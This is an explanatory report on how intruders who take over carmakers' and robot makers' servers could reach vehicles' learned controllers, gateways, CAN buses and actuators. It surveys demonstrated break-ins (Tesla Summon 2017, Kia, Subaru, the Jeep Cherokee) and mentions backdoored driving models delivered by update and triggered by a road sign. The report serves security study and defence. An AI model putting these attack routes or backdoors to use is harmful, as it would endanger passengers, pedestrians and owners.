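# Remote hacking of AI-controlled vehicles and robots through their company servers

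## How a company server is connected to a machine's steering, brakes or blades

Many machines that steer themselves also take instructions from a distance. A robotaxi receives its next destination from the company that operates it, and a robot mower starts work when its owner taps a phone. These instructions pass through the backend, the company servers that hold accounts, send commands and updates to machines, and receive their data. An intruder who controls a backend may be able to influence thousands of machines without going near any of them. UN Regulation 155, the international rule on vehicle cybersecurity published on EUR-Lex, lists several ways such a server can be compromised, including abuse of privileges by staff and break-ins over the internet.

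An attacker who captures the server must still go through the machine's own computers to reach its actuators and cause physical harm. Actuators are the parts that turn a signal into motion, such as brakes, steering motors and blade motors.

### From a phone to a wheel

When a passenger in a driverless car changes the destination mid-ride, the phone app has no direct link to the car, so it sends the request to the company's server, or backend. The backend checks the account and sends the new destination over the mobile network to the telematics unit, a modem in the car. The message then goes to the gateway, the on-board computer that decides which messages pass from internet-connected parts to the driving controls. *Smart Car Privacy* (2025), a survey of attacks on connected cars, notes that layouts vary, but most cars have a central gateway with the other systems grouped around it.

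After the destination passes the gateway, it reaches the learned controller, the trained neural network or set of networks that decides how the machine moves. The controller combines the route with data from the cameras and other sensors and produces a plan for the next few seconds. Low-level control units convert that plan into brake pressure or steering torque. In many cars, these units exchange messages over the CAN bus, an internal network whose classic form includes no proof of who sent a message.

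Other machines have the same layers in simpler form. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and self-driving cars, puts maps, fleet data, remote diagnostics and updates in a cloud layer at the top. The layer that perceives and plans comes next, followed by operating systems and internal communications, with sensors and actuators at the bottom. A cheap household robot may run everything above the motors on one small computer, leaving no gateway for an intruder to cross.

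The car does its own driving because messages from distant staff take too long to arrive. The median one-way delay between a Waymo robotaxi and the company's support staff is about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.1 or 3.5 metres in that time. Legged robots tolerate even less delay. They correct their balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and a 50-millisecond delay on stairs can make one fall, according to Sabouri's *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026). *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore assigns the cloud slower jobs such as shared maps, fleet scheduling and model updates. An intruder who controls the backend gains control of those jobs and faces the same delay.

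### Orders, program code and weights

How the car responds to a message depends on its command set, its program code and its neural network's weights, and an attacker needs a different method to change each one.

The command set is the list of orders that a machine will accept from its backend, so an attacker who captures the server gains nothing by sending an order that isn't on the list. Command sets vary a lot between firms. In early 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators of driverless vehicles what their remote staff could make a vehicle do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that staff can only offer information or advice, and that its trucks accept no remote control of steering, braking or accelerator. Tesla's answer included orders to nudge the car forwards or backwards, lock or unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination.

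Engineers write the instructions in fixed program code. A rule such as "accept no direct steering above this speed" is a line or two that another engineer can read and test.

Learned behaviour is stored separately, in the weights, which are the numbers inside a neural network that training has adjusted until the network's outputs suit its examples. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo, whose code is public, includes a network that produces a sequence of steering and acceleration values for the next time steps. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) counts only 3,462 lines of Python in the released code that runs the model. Those lines feed in images and recent positions and collect the result. They contain no rule for how to treat a wobbling cyclist. The model learned that from driving data. The later Alpamayo 2 was trained on roughly 115,000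 hours of it, according to *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how such models react to hazards.

The car carries its driving model's weights on board. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes large "teacher" networks whose skills the company transfers to smaller "student" networks that can run on board in real time. Sending the car a new destination therefore changes where it goes but not how it drives. To change how it drives, an intruder must deliver different weights or have tampered with the training beforehand. Because no single weight corresponds to "brake", such tampering is also harder to spot than an altered rule in program code.

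### Five routes from the backend to motion

An attacker who controls the server can send an order that the machine already accepts, give the learned controller false information or advice, replace that controller through an update, bypass it and write directly to the actuators, or stop the machine or cut its service. Encrypting the mobile link helps little against any of these. Waymo told Markey that it encrypts traffic between its cars and support systems and that both ends authenticate each other. This keeps out an impostor on the network, but a captured server still passes authentication because it is the real server. The defenses that still help are those on the machine and those that rely on keys the server does not hold.

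**Sending an accepted order.** The intruder can send any order whose conditions the machine currently meets, without finding another flaw. For the car at 50 km/h, that probably means a new destination. The car might take a turn that its passenger did not expect, but the learned controller would still determine when and how fast it turned, and would still brake for a pedestrian. The intruder could not directly order the steering hard left. Tesla's staff can drive a car directly in rare cases, but the company says that they can take control only when the car is stopped and that the car then limits its speed to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo described a tool that moves a stopped car at 2 mph, which staff had never used outside training.

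If these limits run in the car's own code, they still hold after an attacker takes over the company's servers, but they may not if they run in the software at an operator's desk. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) puts such safeguards on the vehicle side, including speed limits that depend on how close other objects are.

Some robots accept a much wider range of remote commands than cars do. Sabouri describes walking robots that people steer through a web browser, with video and commands passing through the maker's cloud. Anyone who controls the cloud service can make such a robot walk or turn, unless the robot applies its own checks. A 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres a second has about 225 joules of kinetic energy, enough to injure someone severely. A two-tonne car at 50 km/h has more than 800 times as much, which is a fair reason to restrict its remote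 commands more tightly.

**An intruder can give the learned controller false information or advice** without changing its weights. The company's servers supply maps and reports of closed roads. They also carry remote assistance, in which a distant person answers questions or suggests a path while the machine keeps driving itself. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) mentions staff who mark lanes as closed, request a particular lane or propose a path. The intruder must also get past the car's own checks, which compare the advice mainly with what its sensors detect.

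All seven operators assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, questions this because of a case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children, and its software sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed while the bus's stop arms were still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents. The report recorded no crash.

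Nothing in the report suggests malice, but an attacker who controlled the backend could send the same answer on purpose. The case shows that one false answer can make a car break a traffic rule, even next to children. It does not show whether the car would have driven on if a child had been in its path, which would be harder for an attacker to bring about. A false lane closure could make the car travelling at 50 km/h change lanes within a few seconds. The car's sensors would still detect a person stepping off the kerb, and nothing about the false closure should make the learned controller ignore them.

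**Replacing the learned controller.** An over-the-air update, meaning new software or a new learned controller sent over a wireless network, can change the driving itself. It can also plant a model backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. To prevent tampering, the maker signs each update with a private key, and the car rejects any file whose digital signature fails the check. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on the security chips that guard such keys, describes a root key under the carmaker's control that authorises further keys, which sign the software. It concludes that the entire fleet's security depends on strict control of the private keys. If the keys are kept well apart from the captured server, the intruder can send a file but the car will not install it. If the server can obtain signatures on request, the check does little to stop the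 intruder.

Uptane, which *zk-ScalHard* (2026) calls the current industry standard for car updates, divides trust further between two repositories. One authenticates the software, and the other specifies what each car should install. The car's computers check the two against each other, so an attacker who captures only one repository should not be able to make the car install malicious software. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) warns that a single compromised update could affect millions of vehicles simultaneously.

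A forged update would not normally affect a car that is already moving, since cars normally install driving software while parked. On a later journey, the replaced controller could steer or accelerate wrongly at any speed, within whatever limits other parts of the car enforce. Waymo has a separate on-board layer that checks every path its learned controller proposes, but Waymo (2026) describes that layer as AI-based too. It presumably has its own weights that also arrive by update, so an intruder able to forge one update might be able to forge both.

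**Writing to the actuators.** This route bypasses the learned controller. The intruder must use access to the server to take control of a computer inside the car, then get messages past the gateway and onto the CAN bus. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) describes an attack that starts with a backdoor in the infotainment unit (the computer behind the dashboard screen), passes through a vulnerable gateway, and ends with forged messages to the brake or steering units. If the gateway is secure, the intruder can't get beyond the infotainment unit but can still read addresses and contacts there.

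Tesla's vice-president of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, told US lawmakers that the controls for accelerating, braking and steering sit in a core layer that nobody can reach from outside the car, according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. He may well be describing the design correctly, but only an attempt to break in can test the claim.

An intruder who controls only the server can do little by this route in the next few seconds. One who got through the gateway weeks earlier could brake or steer the car at 50 km/h against the learned controller's plan, within any limits set by the control units. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, would stop the car in about two seconds and 14 metres, and a driver following closely might not stop as quickly.

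**Stopping the machine or cutting its service** is the easiest route for an intruder, who may only need to switch the server off. Regulation 155 lists it as a separate threat. The result depends on the machine's safe stop, the halt it makes by itself when it can no longer operate safely. Waymo says its cars can drive on without a connection until they find somewhere to pull over. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that a car that loses its connection during assistance moves to or keeps a safe position and comes to a controlled stop. The car at 50 km/h would therefore probably slow to a halt at a place it selects. To cause an emergency stop in the middle of a junction, the intruder would need a command set that includes an emergency stop, or would have to use one of the other routes.

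Even gentle stops can do harm when they happen across a fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic signals, but they sent staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog delayed the replies. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, quotes that explanation from Waymo and describes stranded robotaxis blocking one another, although no attacker was involved. A machine without a proper safe stop may instead fail to stop when it should. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat analysis of robots that run on language models, warns that a broken wireless link may leave the robot carrying out its last order. A mower could keep cutting for this reason.

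### Attacks that never touch the backend

Many well-known attacks on cars and robots don't need a server. Regulation 155 lists interference with short-range radio, infected USB sticks and devices plugged into the diagnostic port separately from backend threats. Thieves can also relay the signal of a keyless car key from close by. Other attacks deceive the sensors. Feng and colleagues review experiments with false satellite signals, lasers aimed at a car's laser scanner, and misleading text placed where a robot's camera will read it.

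At 50 km/h, a deceived sensor could hurt the passenger as badly as a forged brake message, but the attacker needs a person or a device near each machine. Backend access makes possible a fleet-wide attack, in which one intrusion affects many machines because they share a backend, a password or an update. Some attacks combine local and remote elements. Sabouri cites a flaw in walking robots that could spread from one robot to the next over Bluetooth, and a backdoor delivered by an update might stay inactive until the vehicle encounters a particular road sign.

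### What each kind of evidence can show

A demonstration on a real product proves that a chain of flaws worked on that model with the software it had at the time. It is much weaker evidence about the next model, or about the same model after a fix. Incidents in use show how machines behave among real traffic and staff, though no attack caused the ones in Austin and San Francisco. Laboratory experiments on learned controllers usually assume access that a real intruder would first have to gain. They show what a tampered controller could do, but not how an attacker would get it into a car.

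*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) found 70% of the in-vehicle flaws it studied in infotainment units. Another 46 flaws, or 15.5%, were in a mixed group of gateways, driver-assistance systems and simpler control units. These shares reflect where researchers looked and found flaws, so they do not measure how likely an intruder in the infotainment unit is to reach the brakes.

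Company letters and regulations describe what a machine is supposed to do, and companies choose what to leave out of their letters. None of the seven operators told Markey how often its staff step in. Direct evidence is scarce for some machines. Sabouri graded the literature on walking robots by how directly it applies to them, and counted 15 sources that report tests on such robots, 74 peer-reviewed works from neighbouring fields such as cars and drones, and 42 advisories, company documents and similar material.

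## Demonstrations on cars through the maker's servers

Security researchers have taken over carmakers' servers several times and used them to send commands to real cars. In 2017, one command made a car move without a driver. In most later cases, the researchers could locate a car, unlock it and start its engine, but could do little else because the maker had built few other commands for its phone app. The cases differ more in which commands the cars would accept than in how deeply the researchers broke into the servers.

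### A Tesla moved from across the country

In March 2017 Jason Hughes broke into the server Tesla uses to exchange commands and data with its whole fleet. Hughes ran a business selling parts from salvaged Teslas and sometimes reported flaws to Tesla for reward money. According to Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack*, he combined several small flaws to enter Tesla's internal network, where he found and studied a copy of the server's software. He then found a flaw in the server that let him authenticate as any car in the fleet if he knew its vehicle identification number (VIN). He got the VINs from a Tesla database he could now read.

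Posing as a car should yield only that car's data, but according to Electrek, Hughes also had complete control of the server, so he could send commands to cars as Tesla would. The article's author, Fred Lambert, gave Hughes the VIN of his Model S, and Hughes replied with the car's exact location.

Hughes emailed his findings to Aaron Sigel, then Tesla's head of software security, on a Friday afternoon, and Sigel called him within minutes. Hughes asked for the VIN of the Tesla nearest to Sigel. From his home in North Carolina, he then used Summon to move that car, which was in California. Tesla had released Summon in 2016 to let owners move an empty car forwards or backwards, mostly in and out of garages and tight spaces. The company paid Hughes $50,000, several times the highest reward it officially offered. Its staff worked overnight and fixed the main flaw within hours, then fixed the other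 flaws in the chain in a few days.

Hughes's demonstration is the closest precedent for commanding a self-moving car through its maker's server. He sent an order that the car already accepted, and its own software carried it out with nobody at the wheel. He did not steer the car or operate its brakes himself, and he did not need to defeat the gateway. An intruder who sent a robotaxi a false destination would use the same method.

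Summon could move the car only "a few dozen feet", or roughly 10 metres, according to Electrek. That is enough to take a car out of a garage or hurt someone standing between the bumper and a wall. Even at 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, a two-tonne car has 1,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than four times as much as a fast-moving 50 kg robot. Any obstacle detection on board should still have worked, but the demonstration did not test whether the car would stop for a person.

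Four months later Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told US state governors that a fleet-wide hack was one of the company's biggest concerns. He gave the example of a prankster sending every autonomous Tesla to Rhode Island. His audience did not know that Hughes had recently had that kind of access to the fleet. Hughes could not have carried out the prank, because Tesla's cars in 2017 had no command that would send them across the country without a driver.

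Tesla has since added commands that can move a car farther. By 2019 an owner could call a car from across a car park with Smart Summon, which arrived in a software update, according to Hackaday's *Tesla's Smart Summon* (2019). In 2026 Tesla told Senator Markey that its remote staff could change a driverless car's destination. A break-in no worse than the one in 2017 could therefore send a car much farther today. Tesla repaired the 2017 flaws nine years ago, so they offer little guidance on how likely such a break-in is now.

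### Kia, Subaru and the dealers' websites

Several later break-ins started from websites that carmakers had built for dealers and staff, who need wider powers than owners do. In June 2024 the security researcher Sam Curry and four colleagues found that an ordinary visitor to Kia's dealer website could obtain a dealer's privileges, including the power to change whose account a car belonged to. *Hacking Kia* describes a tool the team built to demonstrate the attack, which let someone type in a number plate and send commands to the car after about 30 seconds. The owner received no notification, and the attack worked even if the owner had never paid for Kia's connected services.

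The commands the team could send varied by model and year, and Curry lists them for hundreds of versions. Nearly all of the 2025 cars accepted commands to lock or unlock the doors, start or stop the engine, and sound the horn or flash the lights. Some also gave access to a camera. One version of the 2025 K5 saloon did not accept remote start. Many cars from 2018 and 2019 revealed only their location, and others from those years gave the attacker nothing. The 2015 electric Soul, though older, accepted lock and start commands. The list includes no command to drive, brake or steer.

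The team never released the tool but did try it on a locked rental Kia. The researchers reported the flaws to Kia on 11 June and sent several reminders. On 14 August, 64 days after the report, Kia told them it had fixed the flaws. According to Curry, Kia also found that nobody had exploited the flaws maliciously.

Subaru acted faster when Curry and another researcher, Shubham Shah, broke into its staff website on 20 November 2024, fixing the flaw about 16 hours after they reported it. The site would reset an employee's password without confirming who had asked, and its second login check ran only in the visitor's browser, where the visitor could remove it. According to Curry's *Hacking Subaru*, one employee's account gave them access to almost any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could remotely start, stop, lock, unlock and locate the cars. They published their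 findings in January 2025.

The website held about 1,600 locations from the previous year, accurate to within 5 metres, for a 2023 Impreza that Curry had bought for his mother. The researchers also added themselves as users of a friend's car, with her consent, and unlocked it remotely. She received no message about either step.

Curry thinks such systems are hard to secure at all, because carmakers give so many employees such broad access as part of their normal work. If he is right, fixing the password reset solved only part of the problem, because a dishonest employee, or one tricked by an intruder, would have had many of the same powers without any software flaw.

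Another carmaker's dealer platform had similar weaknesses. Eaton Zveare (2025), in *How I hacked over 1,000 car dealerships across the US*, found that the invitation-only website did not verify invitations. It also did not check whether users had the right to create accounts, so he could make himself a national administrator. This access let him unlock cars remotely, according to CyberInsider's *Web portal flaws allowed hackers to remotely unlock cars across the U.S*, as well as track dealers' loan cars by satellite and cancel deliveries of new cars. The carmaker, which Zveare did not name, fixed the flaws within a week of his report on 3 February 2025.

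### The login servers of 2026

On 7 November 2026 Shah and Curry published two reports about a different part of the backend, the servers that check customers' passwords. Someone who controls such a server can log in as any customer, so they don't need a dealer's or employee's access.

Shah and Curry (2026), in *Hacking Two Automakers*, describe how they gained this control at two carmakers that asked to stay anonymous. Both makers used the same commercial login software. Its administration console still had the supplier's default password, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*, and a filter meant to keep outsiders away from the console failed. The researchers could then run their own programs on the servers and open a session for any customer account held there.

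Despite that access, they gained only the functions in the owner's app. They could see the car's location and other data, lock and unlock the doors, and start and stop the engine. On some models, they could also sound the horn or flash the hazard lights. The app could not release the parking brake or turn the wheels.

The affected servers handled customers in several regions, but Shah and Curry tested the full attack only on US accounts and cars. Both makers fixed the flaw and replaced the exposed credentials within about two hours of the report. An owner would have had trouble noticing the attack. Mascellino explains that the app stayed logged in after the researchers changed the account's email address and password, and that they could divert the app's alerts to themselves.

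The other report, *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* (Shah, 2026), covers an Australian system that the pair examined in July 2026. They first found a staff tool on the open internet, much of which worked without a login. It let them look up customers, switch on features in a car, and add themselves to an owner's account as a second user, but not unlock or start a car. Subaru's staff website had offered those commands directly, but this maker had kept them out of its staff tool, and the researchers spent another two weeks on its login system.

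That separation failed because somebody had left administrator credentials for the login system in web code that any visitor could read. The credentials were meant for a test system, but the researchers used them to take over accounts on the live system, which let them unlock cars.

The evidence covers less than the "most of the world" in Shah's title. Mascellino lists Australia, the United States and Canada across the two reports, and treats the Australian system as belonging to one of the same two makers. Shah gives no repair date for the Australian system.

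### Whether "engine stop" works on a moving car

Remote engine stop looks like the most dangerous command on these lists. If it cut the engine at 50 km/h, the car would coast. The steering would become heavier in many models, and the brake pedal would need more force after a few presses. On a motorway with traffic close behind, that could cause a serious crash.

Remote stop probably doesn't shut off a car that someone is driving. Makers offer remote start so that owners can warm or cool a parked car before a trip, and remote stop cancels it. A car designed for this use should ignore the stop command once someone has taken over with the key. Whether every model does so depends on its code, and a tester could check a model in an afternoon on a closed track. None of the researchers reports having tried the command on a moving car. Curry's team used it on a locked rental Kia, which doesn't show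 how a car on the road would respond.

Hackers can also disable a moving car without going through its maker's server. In the best-known example, quoted in *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015), researchers connected directly to a Jeep and cut its transmission on a highway.

According to the security company Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025), its staff took control of an unnamed carmaker's telematics servers by exploiting a flaw in a contractor's public web application and then weak and carelessly stored passwords. Those servers could send new software to the modem in each car, and the modem accepted a version that Kaspersky had altered. From the modem, the researchers reached the CAN bus and, through it, the engine and transmission. Kaspersky says an attacker could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine while the car was driving.

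This route does not depend on the remote-stop order or any check attached to it. Kaspersky advised the carmaker to ensure that such units check whether commands are authentic, which suggests that the modem failed to verify its software's signature or that the signing arrangement was flawed. The evidence is weaker than for Kia or Subaru. It comes from a press release by a company that sells security products, and the release does not describe a test on a moving car or mention brakes or steering.

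### What the orders could do at worst

Remote start can be dangerous even if the car never moves, because a petrol or diesel engine running in a closed garage produces carbon monoxide, which can kill people in the house. Remote start normally doesn't let a thief drive the car away without its key. Remote unlocking and location data mainly help someone steal from the car or find its owner.

The table gives the worst result that each set of orders would plausibly allow. Apart from the short movement of the Tesla, nobody demonstrated these results on a car.

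| Case | Cars within reach | Orders available | Worst physical result | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2017 | Entire fleet | Summon: short moves forwards or backwards | Car hits or crushes a person at low speed | Hours for the main flaw, days for the rest |
| Kia, 2024 | Most models made after 2013, with orders varying by version | Locate, lock, unlock, start, stop, horn, lights; camera on some | Exhaust poisoning in a closed garage | 64 days |
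| Subaru, 2024 | Almost all connected cars in the US, Canada and Japan | Locate, lock, unlock, start, stop | Exhaust poisoning in a closed garage | About 16 hours |
| Unnamed maker's dealer platform, 2025 | Cars of one brand in the US | Unlock; locate dealers' loan cars | Theft or assault by someone at the car | Within a week |
| Unnamed maker, Kaspersky, 2025 | All of one maker's connected cars | Altered modem software, with access to engine and transmission | Loss of drive or forced gear change at speed | Not published |
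| Two unnamed makers, early 2026 | Connected cars of any customer on the affected servers | Locate, lock, unlock, start, stop; horn and lights on some | Exhaust poisoning in a closed garage | About two hours |
| Australian system, July 2026 | Connected cars of one brand | Lock, unlock, horn, engine functions | Exhaust poisoning in a closed garage | Not published |

Only the Tesla and Kaspersky cases include anything that could move a car or disturb its driving. In the other five, the researchers were limited to the commands available to an owner. They attacked websites and login systems, and stopped once they had proved that they could send these commands. They did not go on to attack the modem or the gateway, so these cases do not show whether a more persistent intruder could have reached the brakes.

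The researchers also worked on one car at a time, with its owner's consent or on cars they had bought or rented. At 30 seconds a car, one copy of the Kia tool running nonstop could take over 2,880 cars a day if nothing in Kia's systems slowed it down. The success of a fleet-wide attack would depend heavily on how many cars it could take over before Kia noticed. That number is unknown, and testing it would have meant taking over strangers' cars.

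The repair times are counted from the day somebody told the maker about the flaw, which may have been exploitable for years before that. Curry says that nobody maliciously exploited the Kia or Subaru flaws, though in Kia's case that assurance came from the company. There is no such assurance for the 2026 cases, and Mascellino points out that neither report describes malicious use or says whether the researchers looked for it.

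A list of successful break-ins also can't show what share of carmakers is vulnerable, because researchers publish the flaws they find and seldom write about searches that fail. Shah and Curry mention one such failure. In earlier years they had found remote access to cars from ten other brands, including Honda, Ford and Porsche, but never to cars from the two makers in their 2026 report. In 2025 that would have looked like evidence of good security at those two makers.

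### The dispute over "control"

The Hughes case became a political matter on 4 February 2026, when the US Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on self-driving cars (*Hit the Road, Mac*, 2026). Senator Andy Kim asked Lars Moravy of Tesla whether any cyber attack on its vehicles had been able to "access data, features or gain control". Moravy replied that if the question was whether anyone had ever taken control of Tesla's vehicles, the answer was "quite simply no". The transcript, *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026), also records a more guarded answer from Waymo's safety chief, who said he was not aware of any such case. Moravy's written statement, *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (2026), does not discuss hacking.

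The news site Electrek, which had told Hughes's story years earlier, replied that Moravy was wrong. Its article *Tesla exec tells Congress 'no one has ever' taken control* cited the car that Hughes had moved remotely from North Carolina. Electrek acknowledged that it knew of no malicious attacker who had taken remote control of a Tesla, and it reported experts' view that the company's security had improved a great deal since 2017.

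Electrek is right on the question Kim asked, because Hughes obtained data when he located Lambert's Model S and used a feature when he moved the car in California. Moravy's version of the question covered only "control", not data or features.

Hughes controlled the car for a few metres, if control means making a car move without its owner's permission. Moravy could answer that he meant direct command of the motors, brakes and steering, which Tesla keeps in its closed core layer. Hughes may never have reached that layer. He sent his order to Summon, and the car's own software passed the necessary instructions to the core layer.

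So a stranger across the country could make a Tesla drive even if attackers couldn't reach its driving controls directly. A person standing behind the car faces the same danger whether the command goes through Summon or straight to the motors.

Another safeguard Moravy described has the same gap. He said two people must sign any new software with separate keys before a Tesla will install it. That is a sensible defence against an altered update like the one Kaspersky describes, but it would not have stopped Hughes, who moved the car using Summon, a feature that was already installed.

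Moravy had spoken of "anyone", and a senator deciding how closely to supervise the industry would reasonably have taken that literally. He may have meant only criminals, because he went on to say that Tesla pays people to try to break into its cars, which suggests that he did not count researchers' successes as takeovers. Electrek also cites a 2016 case that is harder to exclude by defining takeovers narrowly, in which researchers from the Chinese company Tencent operated a Tesla's brakes from 12 miles (19 km) away.

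## Demonstrations that reached a car's brakes and steering

Tencent researchers operated a Tesla's brakes from 12 miles away after getting in through the web browser on the car's own screen. Most other teams that have reached a car's brakes or steering also got in through the car's own equipment, such as its modem or Bluetooth link, rather than through the manufacturer's servers.

These demonstrations still matter for backend attacks, because an intruder who wants to do more than the backend's commands allow must also get through the gateway and onto the CAN bus.

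### From a cable to a phone call

Research on that last step largely began with *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), by Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego. They connected to a car's internal network and sent forged messages that changed the speedometer display, killed the engine, and applied or released individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. The researchers never named the car, but Valasek and Miller write in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015) that people believe it was a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu.

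Critics replied that anyone able to plug into a car could just as easily cut its brake lines. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues at the same two universities answered them in 2011 with *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. They looked for ways into a mid-priced saloon that did not require them to plug anything in themselves. They got in through a doctored song on a CD, the tool that mechanics connect to cars, the Bluetooth link, and a phone call to the telematics unit. Each route gave them complete control of the car's computer systems.

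The attack by phone call most resembles one through the company's servers. The maker designed the telematics unit to obey only the maker's call centre, which proved its identity with a secret key. The researchers did not have the key, but a flaw in the identity check eventually let them through without it. A second flaw, in how the unit handled long messages, let them run their own program on the unit. An intruder in the call centre's systems would presumably have had the key and needed only the second flaw.

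An attacker who controlled the telematics unit could reach the brakes, because the unit was connected to every CAN bus in the car. An attack could even start from the media player, because a few control units sat on more than one bus and the team could reprogram them to pass messages between buses. The researchers had supposed that carmakers separated the buses for security, but industry experts told them that the reasons were mostly bandwidth and ease of integration.

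The team also sent one command to two cars that were more than 1,000 miles apart and connected to a server the researchers had chosen. Both cars carried it out at the same time. For safety, the command only made their audio systems chime.

In another test, the team used the hacked telematics unit to unlock the doors, start the engine and bypass the immobiliser, so a helper could drive the car without its key. The helper drove only forwards and backwards because the team did not want to break the steering lock. An intruder who could only send the remote-start command from an owner's app could not have driven the car without its key.

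### The Jeep's gateway

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius through a cable and made the steering wheel turn. Toyota responded that the industry's concern was wireless hacking from outside the car, and that its own systems were "robust and secure". They then studied the internal networks of many models and chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which had many wireless entry points, a simple network and several features that could move the car.

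The researchers entered over the mobile network and took control of the main processor in the Jeep's infotainment unit. The unit was wired to both of the Jeep's CAN buses, including the one that served the brakes, steering and engine. However, the main processor could reach the buses only through a second chip in the unit, which served as the Jeep's gateway and sent only a set of mostly fixed messages.

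The gateway chip accepted new software without checking who had written it. Miller and Valasek replaced its software with a version that forwarded any message, which let them send messages to every control unit on either bus. The replacement took about 25 seconds and restarted the infotainment unit, which a driver might have noticed. A mistake at this stage would have ruined the infotainment unit.

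Miller (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, doubts that the pair would have gone on to the brakes if the chip had verified its software. He thinks they would have published only the takeover of the infotainment unit. He is describing two researchers with a limited budget, and a state or a criminal group might be more patient.

### Why the worst orders worked only at low speed

Some of the pair's attacks through the CAN bus worked only at low speed. These attacks used diagnostic messages, which mechanics use to test parts. One could stop the engine. Another used a procedure for bleeding the brakes, during which the brakes do not work. Most control units ignore diagnostic messages once a car is travelling faster than about 5 to 10 mph (8 to 16 km/h).

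Steering and automatic braking use ordinary messages, which have no such limit. However, the genuine control unit kept sending messages too, so the brake unit could receive the attacker's command for full braking alongside a message that no braking was necessary. The Prius had followed whichever message arrived more often. The Jeep instead switched off its collision-prevention system, and its parking assistance reacted to conflicting messages in much the same way.

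Miller and Valasek therefore had to silence the genuine parking unit before they could turn the Jeep's steering wheel. They silenced it with a diagnostic message, so the speed limit applied again. In July 2015 they could turn the wheel only in reverse gear, according to *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a public warning from the CERT Coordination Center that drew on reporting by *Wired*.

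The low speed limit greatly reduced the possible harm, since a car at 50 km/h has nearly 40 times the kinetic energy it has at 5 mph. But the limit did not apply to the best-known part of the demonstration, in which the pair disabled the Jeep's transmission on a motorway. The driver had to stop and restart the car to recover.

### A recall and a block on the network

Valasek and Miller first reported a flaw to Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, in October 2014. They did not tell the company until May 2015 that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the mobile network as well as over Wi-Fi. Fiat Chrysler released a repair on 16 July, *Wired* published the story on 21 July, and the company recalled 1.4 million vehicles on 24 July.

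Sprint, the carrier that connected the cars, also blocked the route through its network. Fiat Chrysler says this happened on 23 July, while the researchers say 24 July. The block required no action from owners, but the recall fixed each car only when its owner or a dealer installed the new software. After the block, an attacker had to be near an unrepaired car to hack it.

A block of this kind would do much less against an intruder in the maker's server, because the carrier has to let that server's traffic through. The Jeep case also shows that a flaw in the cars can take much longer to repair than one in a server, where a single fix covers every car at once.

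The researchers estimated that up to 471,000 vehicles on the road were vulnerable, according to Fortune (2015). The recall was larger and covered every model that might be affected. Miller has since used the recall figure for the number of vehicles he could have attacked from his living room. By either count, one flaw exposed many vehicles, and the 2015 paper mentions a self-spreading program as a way to reach all of them.

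Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no criminal attack on its vehicles, but it would have had trouble noticing one. Miller recalls that he and Valasek attacked the Jeep hundreds of times and reprogrammed its control units tens of times, and that the car never sent Chrysler a report.

### Steering at speed in 2016

A year later the pair returned with the same Jeep and removed most of the speed restriction on their attacks. They stopped a genuine control unit from sending messages by misusing its software-update mode, which avoided the need for a diagnostic message while the car was moving. The unit's messages then no longer conflicted with the forged ones. Fowler (2016), in *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method*, describes a video of the Jeep turning so hard that it left skid marks. Another turn put it in a ditch beside a cornfield. The researchers could also brake the car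 at speed and make it accelerate through its cruise control.

The researchers did all this through a cable. Kerner (2016), in *Car Hackers Return to Black Hat to Reveal New Flaws*, reports that they used a USB port because the repair and Sprint's block had shut them out. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hijack Jeep’s Steering, Brakes, Acceleration* instead reports that they used the diagnostic port. Fiat Chrysler said that the 2015 fixes would have prevented a remote version of the attack, but the researchers thought the updated infotainment software was unlikely to stop them.

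Fiat Chrysler was right that nobody had shown a new way to break in remotely. But the 2015 repair closed a way into the infotainment unit, while the 2016 work concerned the control units on the CAN bus. Those units would still have to stop any attacker who found another way in or came through a compromised server, and the company's answer did not address that. The pair called for a device that detects and blocks intrusions on the car's network, and for control units that refuse unsigned software.

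### Where the actuators came from

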